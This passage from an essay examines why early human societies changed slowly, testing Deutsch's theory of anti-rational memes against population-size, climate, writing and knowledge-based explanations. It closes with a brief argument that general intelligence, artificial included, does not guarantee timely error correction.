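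Anthropologists who have lived with foragers usually describe something close to the opposite. In *Intimate Fathers* (1991), Barry Hewlett reported that Aka parents rarely hit a small child, and that if one parent did, the other could treat it as grounds for divorce. Aka parents let infants handle small knives and digging sticks. Melvin Konner, who studied the !Kung of Botswana, found that mothers nursed their babies many times a day, responded quickly when they cried, and weaned them at three or four. Older !Kung children did little work and spent most of their time playing in mixed-age groups. In *The Anthropology of Childhood* (2008), David Lancy drew on reports from societies of every kind and concluded that adults seldom set out to teach children outside modern societies. Children learn mainly by watching, playing at adult tasks and helping when they can.

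Differences in child-rearing across societies are a further problem for Deutsch. *Relation of Child Training to Subsistence Economy* (Barry, Child and Bacon, 1959) compared 104 societies and found that farmers and herders tended to train children to be obedient and responsible, while hunters and fishers put more weight on self-reliance and achievement. Foragers changed more slowly than farmers, but they should have changed faster if coercion in childhood were the main cause of stasis.

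The evidence is mixed. Konner's !Kung were unusually indulgent even for foragers. Hadza parents in Tanzania are stricter, and their children gather much of their own food. In central Australia, older Arrernte men circumcised boys, later cut them again, and showed them sacred objects that the boys had to keep secret from women on pain of death. Deutsch opened his 1994 essay by comparing an English boarding school to cultures that mark their members with scars, and the Arrernte rites are the sort of custom he meant.

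Adults can also shape a child's feelings without force. In *Inuit Morality Play* (1998), Jean Briggs described how adults in a small Arctic camp playfully asked a three-year-old girl alarming questions, such as why she didn't kill her baby brother. The girl had to work out what she felt and what people expected of her. Briggs thought this gave Inuit values a strong emotional hold. Deutsch could cite the practice as support, because it makes the values very hard to question. But it works by making the child think, which doesn't sound like disabling her creativity.

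Foragers can also be sharp critics of one another's claims. In 1976 Nicholas Blurton Jones and Konner described discussions they had held with !Kung hunters about animal behavior. The hunters distinguished what they had seen from what they had heard or inferred from tracks. They doubted one another's stories and readily admitted when they didn't know something. Deutsch allows that coercion in one area of life mostly impairs thinking in that area, so he could accept that people who reason well about antelope might be unable to question their marriage rules. But he can't easily reconcile that with his claim that prehistoric people felt revulsion at any novel behavior.

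People in slowly changing societies have often taken up new things quickly when they had the chance. The Cheyenne lived in farming villages until they acquired horses in the eighteenth century, and within a few generations they were mounted buffalo hunters with a different economy and politics. Hoehl and colleagues describe the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members saw European goods arriving and hoped that their ancestors would send them some too. They gave up many of their own rituals, built wooden airplanes and radio stations, and drilled with wooden bayonets. Their theory was wrong, but they had thought of a new explanation and changed their lives to act on it. Outsiders had upset both societies, so neither case shows what would have happened without that contact. But people whose upbringing had destroyed their ability to consider anything new could not have responded this way.

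### Whether culture needs replicators

Deutsch treats memes as *replicators*, things that cause copies of themselves. Critics of Dawkins have long disputed that ideas are replicators. Susan Blackmore, who defends meme theory in *Gene and Meme*, lists several of their objections, including that nobody can say where one meme ends and another begins, and that people change ideas on purpose while genes change at random.

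In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), Dan Sperber argued that people seldom copy ideas in the strict sense. Someone who hears a colleague whistling a familiar tune may start whistling it too, but the tune was already in her memory and the sound only triggered it. In other cases, learners use what they observe as a clue and reconstruct the rest. If one person after another copies a meaningless scribble, it soon becomes unrecognizable, but a five-pointed star survives because each person sees that it is a star and draws one.

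This is a weaker objection to Deutsch than to Dawkins, because Deutsch agrees that learners have to work ideas out for themselves. But it explains stability differently than he does. Ghost stories may stay similar for centuries because all human minds find the same things frightening and easy to remember. If so, the stories can persist without any custom that disables people's criticism.

*An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (Gabora, 2013) objects that the changes people make to ideas and objects build up so quickly that they swamp any slow selection among copies. Natural selection works on organisms because they don't pass on most of what happens to them in life. A mouse that loses its tail still has young with tails. In culture, once someone has put a handle on a cup, everyone can make cups with handles. Deutsch says something similar about dynamic societies, but he thinks static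 ones differ because they have almost eliminated deliberate change. Gabora's argument therefore makes the early stages of Deutsch's account harder to believe, since anti-rational memes would have had to evolve by slow selection while people were still free to alter them.

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, showed that a culture can be stable even if everyone copies badly. A simple calculation illustrates one way this can happen. Suppose that each potter learns from one teacher and makes pots whose height differs from the teacher's by a random error of about 10 millimetres. Over *t* generations the errors add up to about 10 × √*t*, so after a hundred generations the pots will typically be 100 millimetres taller or shorter than they were. Now suppose that there are always *N* = 100 potters and that each aims at the average of *n* = 10 pots that she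 has seen, with the same random error *σ*. Most of the errors cancel out, and the average height in the group drifts in each generation by only about

√(*σ*² × *n* / ((*n* − 1) × *N*)),

or roughly 1 millimetre. After a hundred generations it has moved by about 10.

These potters are as careless as before, and nobody has stopped them from thinking, but their tradition is ten times as stable. Averaging would also dilute an improvement, because a potter with a better design is only one of the ten whose designs a learner averages. Deutsch was thinking of ideas that people recognize as better and choose to adopt, and averaging doesn't explain why they would ignore those. But many improvements are hard to recognize. For example, a slightly better way of firing clay may only make a difference to how many pots crack over a year. For changes like that, Deutsch is wrong to infer that accurate transmission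 over many generations requires someone to suppress the alternatives.

### Identifying an anti-rational meme

Deutsch uses anti-rational memes to explain why prehistoric societies were static, but his main evidence that prehistoric people had such memes is the stasis itself. To avoid circular reasoning, he needs a way to identify these memes that doesn't rely on how long they have lasted.

The essay does suggest some tests. Deutsch advises people to be suspicious of any complex behavior that successive generations repeat accurately, and more suspicious if it frustrates their own aims or continues after its stated justification has disappeared. Accurate repetition is itself stasis, but the other two signs are independent of it. He applies these tests to the teaching of Latin in English private schools. If the pupils passed Latin on because they loved it, they would stay interested in it as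 adults. Few do, so he tentatively concludes that the schooling leaves them distressed at the thought of their own children not learning it.

This could be checked, and Latin seems to be a bad example for Deutsch. Until 1960, Oxford and Cambridge required Latin for admission, so a father who hated Latin but wanted his son to go to Oxford had a good reason to pay for it. After the universities dropped the requirement, far fewer pupils took Latin. Most parents had evidently been responding to an incentive, and their distress ended when the incentive did.

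Footbinding in China is a harder case. For centuries, mothers who had gone through the same agony broke and bound their small daughters' feet. This makes footbinding a strong candidate for a custom that survives by harming children. Yet in Tinghsien, a rural county south of Beijing, almost every woman born before 1890 had bound feet, and no girl born after 1919 did. Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) explains both the persistence and the collapse by the marriage market. No family could stop alone, because a daughter with natural feet might not find a husband. Reformers made it safe to stop by getting groups of families to pledge together that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

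If Mackie is right, many of these mothers could imagine not binding, and would have preferred it, long before they could safely act on the thought. Deutsch could answer that the reformers also argued against the custom and told people how things were done abroad, and that his theory predicts the collapse of old memes when a society starts to change. Both did happen. But the speed of the change suggests that the custom lasted more because of an unfavorable bargain than because of damaged minds, since damage done in childhood should have stayed with the women for the rest of their lives.

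Some customs pass Deutsch's tests better. Some people who leave a strict religion feel guilty for decades about breaking rules they no longer believe in, even when they live among strangers who would never punish them. The guilt continues without the justification or the penalty, and their upbringing does seem to be the cause. So anti-rational memes probably exist, and researchers could find them by studying what people do once nobody enforces a custom, but they can't do this for the toolmakers of the Middle Stone Age.

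## Other explanations of slow change

Nobody can examine the toolmakers of the Middle Stone Age for anti-rational memes, so Deutsch's case about them depends heavily on whether anything else could have kept their tools so similar for so long. Several possible explanations don't require anyone to have suppressed criticism. People may have been too few to keep what they invented, or too scattered to combine it. The ice-age climate may have made farming impossible. Without writing, people had to remember everything they knew, and they couldn't easily improve a technique if they didn't know why it worked.

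A late change in the brain would also explain why early societies changed so slowly. Gabora (2024), in *How Does Culture Evolve?*, proposes that people became able to switch between logical and free-associating thought between 100,000 and 30,000 years ago, perhaps through a mutation in the gene FOXP2. Neanderthals also had the human form of FOXP2, which makes it a poor candidate, though Gabora allows that the mutation may have been in another gene. Even if the proposal is right and the change came as late as 30,000 years ago, people took almost 20,000 more years to begin farming.

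### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed how people can lose a skill even when everyone tries to learn it from the best. Suppose *N* people make fishing nets, and each has a score for skill. In the next generation, everyone copies the best net-maker. Most learners do worse than she did, because the details are hard to see, but a few do better by luck or experiment.

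Henrich describes the copying with two numbers. The copying loss, *α*, is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's score. The spread, *β*, is how much learners differ in what they make of the same lesson. He assumes that their scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward high scores, whose average lies 0.577*β* above its peak. The best of *N* people on this curve will typically be *β* ln *N* better than the average person. Learners who copy her fall short of her by *α* − 0.577*β* on average. Subtracting the shortfall from the head start gives the change in average skill per generation:

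Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore grows only if *N* is larger than *e* raised to the power (*α*/*β* − 0.577). When *α* is seven times *β*, the threshold is about 616 learners. When it is nine times *β*, the threshold is about 4,550. With *β* set at 1, a fall from 5,000 learners to 800 has these effects:

| Learners | Change per generation, easier skill (*α* = 7) | Change per generation, harder skill (*α* = 9) |
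|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |

The smaller population keeps improving at the easier skill while it loses the harder one. Henrich thinks the loss stops when people have settled for something simple enough for a population of their size, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one.

This directly challenges Deutsch, who infers from the lack of lasting improvements that hardly anyone thought of them. In a population below the threshold, clever people can repeatedly invent a better net, but their pupils lose the design each time and archaeologists find no trace of it.

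### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and the old, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and estimates 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

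At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none in slightly younger layers. The Tasmanians probably also stopped making fitted winter clothes, which people elsewhere sewed with bone tools. But their stone tools became slightly finer. This counts against the archaeologist Rhys Jones's suggestion of a "slow strangulation of the mind", which should have made the stone tools worse too. The model allows for both trends, since isolation does the most damage to skills that are hard to copy.

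Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians sensibly gave up things they didn't need in their climate. Henrich compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived somewhat farther south and also hunted seals and birds and gathered shellfish. The Fuegians used nets and barbed fishing spears, sewed robes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

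Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject most of this. They hold that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If a shortage of learners destroyed the hardest skills first, the baskets should have disappeared before the bone points. Vaesen and colleagues also credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

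The objection about bone points is a good one, with no obvious answer in Henrich's model. But the objection does less to explain the contrast with the mainland. If the Tasmanians never had nets and boomerangs to lose, the question remains why they didn't develop them in 10,000 years, and a small population is still a reasonable answer.

Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites until about 5,000 years ago and absent after 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors reported that the islanders were disgusted by fish and refused it. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suspects that the old bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Either way, a shortage of skilled teachers might explain why they had no fish traps, but not why they refused fish that others had caught. Their refusal looks more like a taboo, which Deutsch would expect in a static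 society.

### Whether numbers matter elsewhere

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the most common practice, a larger population does not help. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the 2004 paper had covered this. If people learn from the best a fraction *p* of the time and from their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The effect of population size disappears only if *p* is zero, and the Aka, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents.

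Henrich's argument is the stronger one in that exchange. The larger weakness of his model is that nobody has measured *α* or *β* for any prehistoric skill, so we can't tell which side of the threshold a given band was on.

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) applied a version of the model to the Upper Paleolithic. They simulated 100 groups on an imaginary landscape for 100 generations, with people moving between groups. Skill rose further where groups lived closer together or people traveled farther. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, so contact mattered more than total numbers.

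Genetic estimates put Europe's effective population at about 2,900 at the start of its Upper Paleolithic, 45,000 years ago. Effective populations are usually much smaller than the number of people alive. Sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, not long before beads and engraved ochre became more common there. If density drove these changes, southern Asia should have changed about 52,000 years ago, but the first evidence of change there is 20,000 years younger. The estimates also include no fall in the African population that would explain why some of these practices vanished there after 70,000 years ago.

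The European estimate ranges from about 280 to 16,000, so neither the match in Africa nor the mismatch in Asia is strong evidence for or against the theory. Newer estimates from more genes fit the theory less well. Vaesen and colleagues report that, by those estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when the new practices appeared, and Europe's was at its lowest when the Upper Paleolithic began.

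Studies of recent societies are no more decisive. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of people's tools. Six found no effect of population size, and in four of those the best predictor was environmental risk, since people tend to make more specialized tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation. Mark Collard, one of the critics, co-wrote one of the two studies that did find an effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

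Henrich and colleagues answer that the relevant number is how many people share information, not how many a census counts. A band of 30 that meets its neighbors every summer may belong to a pool of thousands. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures contact separately. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* reports that the relevant number depends a good deal on how people learn and on the shape of their networks. For example, it can drop sharply when many people learn from one person.

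### Too much contact

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested whether contact helps most when everybody can see what everybody else is doing. Groups of six people played a computer game in which they mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines of discovery. Players had 72 tries each, and could reach the best remedies only by combining advanced ingredients from both lines.

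In some groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every try. Other groups consisted of three pairs, and from the halfway point a player occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups did better at first but stopped improving after about 35 tries, and none of them reached the advanced stage of both lines. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached it, and all seven went on to combine the two lines.

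Players in the fully connected groups saw a good remedy and copied it, usually within two tries, and then the other line no longer looked worth exploring. Nobody suppressed anything, so open-minded people can get stuck simply by learning from success. In a follow-up, *Divide and conquer* (2018), Derex, Charles Perreault and Boyd concluded that an intermediate amount of division works best.

The game was much easier for small groups than the Ice Age was, because its players never forgot a recipe. Two real toolmakers working alone might lose their discovery before a visitor came. Still, the game gives a reason to doubt that prehistoric people were slow to innovate only because they met too rarely.

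### Ice-age weather

Large, settled populations need a reliable supply of food, and the climate may have prevented farming for most of our species' existence. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) bases this argument on ice cores from Greenland and mud cores from the sea floor. The last ice age was dry, its air held little of the carbon dioxide that plants need to grow, and its climate was extremely changeable. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since, and some warm and cold spells lasted only a decade or two.

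Domesticating plants is slow. In the Near East, people were gathering wild wheat and barley about 11,000 years ago, and their descendants were living in farming villages some 2,000 years later. Ice-age foragers who began domesticating plants would have faced a ruinous change of climate long before they finished. The climate became stable about 11,600 years ago, and people then took up farming independently in several parts of the world.

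Richerson and colleagues add that farming became more or less compulsory once it was possible, because farmers could feed more people from the same land and crowd out their neighbors. They doubt the older idea that growing populations forced people to farm. A band of 25 people growing at 1 per cent a year would become half a million in a thousand years, so population pressure must have been present nearly all the time and can't explain why farming began when it did.

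Warm, stable weather alone did not lead people to farm. Foragers in Australia and much of western North America never took up farming, although some of their land suited it. *Homo sapiens* also did not farm during a warm period that lasted several thousand years, about 125,000 years ago. Climate may have encouraged farming less directly. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* proposes that sharper seasons triggered it, since people who must store food for the winter have a reason to settle near their stores.

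Hunting can also limit population growth in a way that farming doesn't. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes how better weapons can make people such effective predators that their prey collapses, whereas a better way of growing wheat leads to more wheat. An improvement in hunting may therefore undo the population growth it made possible. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger suggest in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that western Eurasia could support more hunters with advanced tools because game survived in the bitterly cold northeast, where few people could follow it.

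Climate is probably the best available explanation for why nobody farmed in the last ice age, and it requires no assumptions about the human mind. But it explains only the absence of things that depend on farming. It does not explain, for example, why people did not boil water before washing wounds, which they could have done in cold weather.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer treated population as both a cause and a result of invention. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows until living standards fall back to a fixed level, so better technology produces more people instead of richer ones. He also assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. If *p* is the population and *g* is inventiveness per person, technology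 improves at the rate *gp*. Since population keeps pace with technology, it also grows at a rate proportional to *p*. A population twice as large therefore has twice as many ideas and grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Another explanation is that progress was slow in the Stone Age because there were so few people to make it. In its simplest form, this theory implies that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Kremer's figures put the world's population at a million in 300,000 BC, growing by 0.0004 per cent a year. In 1960 there were 3 billion people, and growth was 2 per cent a year. The population had become 3,000 times larger and its growth rate about 4,600 times higher, which is a close match for so simple a theory. The fit is worse in between. Around 4000 BC the population was growing about 20 times too fast for its size, and between AD 200 and 400 it didn't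 grow at all. The earliest figures are also little better than guesses.

Kremer found further support in regions that rising seas separated at the end of the ice age. Eurasia and Africa together had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and by 1500 their technology ranked in the same order. But there are very few cases, and they differ in other ways. For instance, Eurasia had far more large animals that people could tame.

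### Counting person-years

Kremer's population figures let us check how far the number of people alone can explain why change was slow in some periods and fast in others. A person-year is one year of one person's life. The table assumes steady percentage growth between the dates of Kremer's figures and uses 10,000 BC as a round date for the start of farming.

| Period | Years | Person-years | Growth in population |
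|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 290,000 | 590 billion | 4 times |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1700 | 11,700 | 680 billion | 150 times |
| 1700 to 1900 | 200 | 190 billion | 2.7 times |

Population size alone can't explain why discoveries came so much faster after 1700. The two centuries after 1700 contain about an eighth of all the person-years in the table. If discoveries came at a constant rate per person-year, about an eighth of what people knew in 1900 would have been less than 200 years old. In fact, nearly all of chemistry was less than 200 years old, as were the theory of evolution, the germ theory of disease and almost everything known about electricity. The five centuries before 1700 contain slightly more person-years, about 215 billion, but produced nothing comparable until near their end.

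Kremer could fairly reply that ideas multiply instead of adding up, so in his model every hundred billion person-years should increase the population by roughly the same factor. The factors are about 1.3 before farming, 2.1 from farming to 1700, and 1.7 afterwards, so by this measure the period after 1700 was not unusual. Population size may therefore explain much of the change in how many people technology could feed. But by 1900 James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism had helped to feed hardly anyone, so a theory that measures knowledge by population leaves them out.

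If the average population before farming was 200,000 instead of 2 million, the first total falls to 59 billion. The second total is more reliable because most of it comes from the last 3,000 years. The comparison also leaves out differences between people. Small children lived many of the years in every period, and a hermit counts the same as a member of the Royal Society, although they differed greatly in what they could read and whom they could talk to.

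Literacy alone doesn't explain why change was slower before 1700 than after. If one person in twenty could read between AD 1 and 1700, and one in seven between 1700 and 1900, there were about 24 billion person-years of readers in the earlier period and 28 billion in the later one. These literacy rates are guesses. Readers after 1700 had printed books, cheaper post and scientific journals, so they had much more to read and could answer one another within weeks.

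### Writing as memory

Some errors are invisible without records. In about 130 BCE the Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared the position of the star Spica with the one Timocharis had recorded about 160 years earlier. The star had moved about two degrees relative to the equinox. The movement is about one degree in 72 years, so nobody could have noticed it in a lifetime, however intelligent or free to criticize they were. A society without writing could hardly have discovered that the stars move relative to the equinox.

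Writing also weakens both obstacles in Henrich's model. Readers can recheck details, which reduces the copying loss, and can learn from people who are dead or far away, which increases the number of teachers. Societies without writing can preserve some memories for a very long time. Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid argued in 2016 that stories from 21 places on the Australian coast preserve memories of the sea rising more than 7,000 years ago. But a striking story about a flood is much easier to pass on than a table of star positions.

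Writing preserves mistakes as well as it preserves knowledge. The Greek physician Galen, who dissected animals, taught in the second century that the human lower jaw consists of two bones. Around 1200, Abd al-Latif, a physician from Baghdad, examined many skeletons after a famine in Egypt, saw that the jaw was one bone, and wrote this down. European anatomists went on teaching Galen's version until Andreas Vesalius corrected it in 1543. They had books and could examine jaws themselves, but they trusted Galen more than what they saw.

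### Knowing why things work

The economic historian Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained technological progress requires. His book *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) divides *useful knowledge* into knowledge of how nature behaves and knowledge of how to do things. People can have a technique that works without knowing why it works. They then have little idea what to try next and can't tell which parts of the technique matter.

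Even a large, literate and well-connected population can lose a skill because it doesn't know why the skill works, as the Tasmanians may have done. From 1795 the Royal Navy gave sailors lemon juice, which nearly eliminated scurvy, though nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, because people believed that acidity cured scurvy. An Arctic expedition of 1875 then suffered a serious outbreak.

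Mokyr thinks that progress before about 1800 kept petering out. He attributes the change in Europe to scholars and craftsmen learning from each other, and to books, encyclopedias and societies that made knowledge easier to find. Scientific explanations led to new techniques, and techniques such as better lens grinding gave scientists new things to explain.

Joel Mokyr holds that a society has to be open to new ideas, because every invention threatens somebody's living. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he argues that Europe benefited from being politically divided while its scholars belonged to a single intellectual community. A writer whose ruler banned his books could move to another country and still reach the same readers. Descartes lived mostly in the Netherlands, and Pierre Bayle fled there from France. This resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's game, except that Europe's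 rulers were trying to suppress ideas and couldn't coordinate well enough to succeed.

Other economic historians give ideas a smaller role. Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain mechanized first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines paid for themselves there but not in France or India. This is a serious alternative to Mokyr's account of the first cotton mills, but it does much less to explain why people wanted to know what causes cholera.

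### Athens against the world

Deutsch addresses population directly only in a footnote to his 2019 essay. He agrees with the science writer Matt Ridley that more people make for faster progress, but says that this has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens "versus the rest of the world at the time." Athens and its countryside had perhaps 300,000 inhabitants, many of them slaves, and Kremer puts the world's population in 500 BC at 100 million. Athens therefore had about one in 300 of the world's people, but produced far more than that share of the period's philosophy, drama and political thought.

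This refutes a theory based on headcount alone, but Kremer doesn't hold one. He says that inventiveness per person varies with institutions, and that over short periods this may matter more than population. Athens is also a poor example of a small population in Henrich's sense, because it drew on the ideas of millions of people. Anaxagoras, Protagoras, Herodotus and Aristotle all came from elsewhere, the Greeks had adapted their alphabet from the Phoenicians', and Athenian ships traded from Egypt to the Black Sea.

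Sparta would be a better comparison for Deutsch to use. It was also Greek, had the same alphabet and lay about 150 kilometres from Athens in a straight line, but it contributed almost nothing to science or philosophy after the sixth century BCE. The Spartans could have had the same contacts as the Athenians but chose to keep foreigners out. Popper's account explains that choice, while population size and geography don't.

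### Rivals and partners of the Popper–Deutsch account

Henrich's model competes most directly with Deutsch's explanation, because in it good ideas are lost through bad copying rather than damaged minds. The climate account competes with Deutsch's over farming. If Richerson and colleagues are right, no society would have grown wheat 30,000 years ago, however critical it was. A late change in the brain would undermine Deutsch's explanation more completely, since people who lived before it would not have been universal explainers.

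Even Henrich's equation can include suppression, because a society that punishes anyone who does things differently reduces *β*, the spread of learners' results. With *α* at 7, cutting *β* from 1 to 0.78 raises the number of learners needed from 616 to about 4,550. A fairly mild dislike of novelty, far short of the relentless oppression that Deutsch describes, could therefore have stopped progress in a small population that would otherwise have managed it. Kremer's model can also include suppression, as a low value of *g*.

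The remaining explanations fit easily with Popper's views. Writing provides the record of past errors that a critical institution needs, and partial isolation preserves rival ideas for it to compare. Mokyr's openness to new ideas is close to what Popper meant by an open society, but Mokyr usefully adds that people need explanations to work from as well as permission to criticize.

Population, climate and writing are least useful for explaining why moral errors persist. The Roman Empire had perhaps 60 million people, good roads, a mild climate and plenty of books, and it kept slaves for as long as it lasted. The main rival explanation for the persistence of slavery is that lawmakers profited from it.

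## Whether the counterexample succeeds

General intelligence did not prevent the long delay, whether the cause was suppression, small populations, the climate or the interests of slave owners. The case against relying on intelligence to correct errors runs as follows:

1. Early members of *Homo sapiens* were general intelligences.
2. Their societies kept serious errors, both factual and moral, for thousands of generations.
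3. So general intelligence does not ensure that a society corrects its errors.
4. What these societies lacked was a tradition of criticism, or some other condition that general intelligence does not supply.
5. Another general intelligence, such as an artificial one, might lack that condition too.

Critics can dispute any of these steps, and the argument also depends on what it means to say a mind "can" correct its errors.

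### Whether early people were universal explainers

The quickest way to reject the counterexample is to deny that early people were general intelligences. If people became able to create explanations only a few thousand years ago, there was no long period in which general intelligences left their errors uncorrected.

Nobody can date this ability directly. In an interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2021), Deutsch said there is almost no evidence about the prehistory of ideas. He guessed that the brain's capacity for memes grew quickly until people could create explanations, and that they then "never used it for further tens or hundreds of thousands of years" except to copy one another. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. On his view, then, skulls can't settle the date, because a brain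 of modern size or shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ability.

Living people are better evidence. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians separated from those of Europeans at least 50,000 years ago, and the ancestors of the San of southern Africa separated from those of everyone else more than 100,000 years ago. Their descendants can learn the same physics and law. David Unaipon, a Ngarrindjeri man born on a South Australian mission in 1872, patented an improved handpiece for shearing sheep in 1909. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestors of all these peoples already had the ability. Otherwise it must have evolved more than once or spread later by interbreeding, and so few outsiders reached Australia that interbreeding is hard to believe there. Counting from 50,000 years ago, there were about 2,000 generations before Newton, which is enough for the argument.

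A later date would not help the optimist with slavery anyway. Aristotle was a general intelligence if anyone was, and about 160 generations separate the laws of Ur-Nammu from abolition in Brazil. If the optimist counts people as universal explainers only once they start correcting their errors, then the claim that general intelligences correct their errors is true by definition, and nobody could use it to predict what a new kind of mind would do. Deutsch would also have to give up his theory that creativity evolved because people needed it to copy one another.

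If the ability is recent, the sceptics' argument is weaker too. They can no longer cite most of the 300,000 years, including their best evidence, which concerns technology. The remaining few thousand years, in which people kept slaves but also invented writing, mathematics and written law, show slow and patchy correction, which is much less alarming than near-total stasis.

### Which errors lasted

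Prehistoric people must have corrected many errors that archaeologists will never discover, because a mistake corrected 40,000 years ago usually leaves no trace. When James Cook's ship stopped for repairs in northern Australia in 1770, some of the crew ate cycad seeds and became violently ill. Aboriginal Australians ate the same seeds safely because their ancestors had learned from such mistakes and worked out how to soak the poison out.

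So early societies did correct some errors. The errors that lasted were mostly hard to notice or hard to act on. Poisonous food makes people ill within hours, while an infection from dirty hands appears days later, in only some of the people exposed, and looks much like bad luck. Slavery was easy to notice, but the people it hurt most had no power to end it. General intelligence seems to deal well with errors that quickly hurt the people who make them, and much less well with other errors.

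Another difficulty is that the claim about general intelligence concerns minds, whereas the counterexample concerns what whole societies did. Mothers who disliked footbinding had already found the error but could not stop alone. An optimist could therefore say that each mind corrected its own errors well enough and only the society failed. This distinction is fair, but it gives little reason for optimism, because a civilization of error-correcting minds could then stay wrong for a very long time.

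### Three meanings of "can correct its errors"

"Any general intelligence can correct its errors" can mean that such an intelligence is able to correct its errors, that it eventually will, or that it will before great harm is done. People who argue about prehistory often switch between these claims without saying so.

Prehistory does not count against the claim that general intelligences are able to correct their errors, because a capacity can exist for ages before anyone uses it. People 50,000 years ago could have learned to read, since their descendants do so without any known change in the brain, but nobody read anything for another 45,000 years. The same may be true of science and of opposition to slavery. However, people who are able to learn something can't be relied on to do it.

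The claim about eventual correction is harder to test. If a society has the same small chance *h* of correcting an error each year, the chance that the error is still there after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). This falls towards zero however small *h* is, so a constant chance and unlimited time would guarantee correction. But the society may die out first, or the chance may shrink. Deutsch himself holds that static societies slowly evolve towards more faithful copying, which suggests that the chance does shrink. Suppose it starts at one in 100,000 a year and halves every 10,000 years. The yearly chances add up to about 0.14, so although correction is possible every year, the society has an 87 per cent chance of never correcting the error.

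Humans did correct many of their oldest errors, which is some evidence that general intelligences eventually do so, though the long delay is some evidence against it. Neither is strong evidence, because our species is only one case.

The delay counts heavily against the claim that correction comes before great harm is done. The Population Reference Bureau roughly estimates that about 94 billion people had been born by 1650. If nearly half of them died before adulthood, as Volk and Atkinson's figures suggest, more than 40 billion children had died by then. Better knowledge, such as an understanding of infection, could have saved most of them, since child mortality in rich countries is now below 1 per cent.

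Deutsch is committed only to the claim that general intelligences can correct their errors, not that they will. He told Patel that a universal mind can be good or evil. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes optimism as a way of "explaining failure, not prophesying success." He writes that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time." That principle does not imply that they will know enough in time. He does say in his 1994 essay that rational memes must eventually displace the harmful memes of static societies, but only in a dynamic society that lasts long enough.

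He can therefore hold both that people are universal explainers and that they spent most of their history in static societies. The argument from prehistory refutes the stronger claim that, because its members are universal explainers, a successor civilization with bad values can be left to outgrow them. Someone who makes that claim can retreat to saying only that the civilization is able to outgrow its values. The counterexample doesn't refute this, but mere ability gives no reason to expect the change to happen soon, or at all.

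### What early societies lacked

Popper and Deutsch would say that the missing condition was a tradition of criticism. Lloyd, in *On Aspects of the Status Quaestionis*, gives a reason to put this more carefully. Jack Goody's later work held that writing made the difference because readers could go back over a text and find fault with it. Lloyd objects that people in societies without writing also express sceptical opinions, and that writing can discourage criticism when a text becomes an authority or a sacred revelation.

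If Lloyd is right, people in static societies did criticize one another's ideas. The !Kung hunters, for example, often doubted one another's stories about animals. Such people seem to have lacked a way to build on criticism, so that one person's doubt led to a better theory, which the next generation inherited and doubted in turn. This is still close to what Popper meant by a tradition, but it depends on memory and contact as well as on attitudes.

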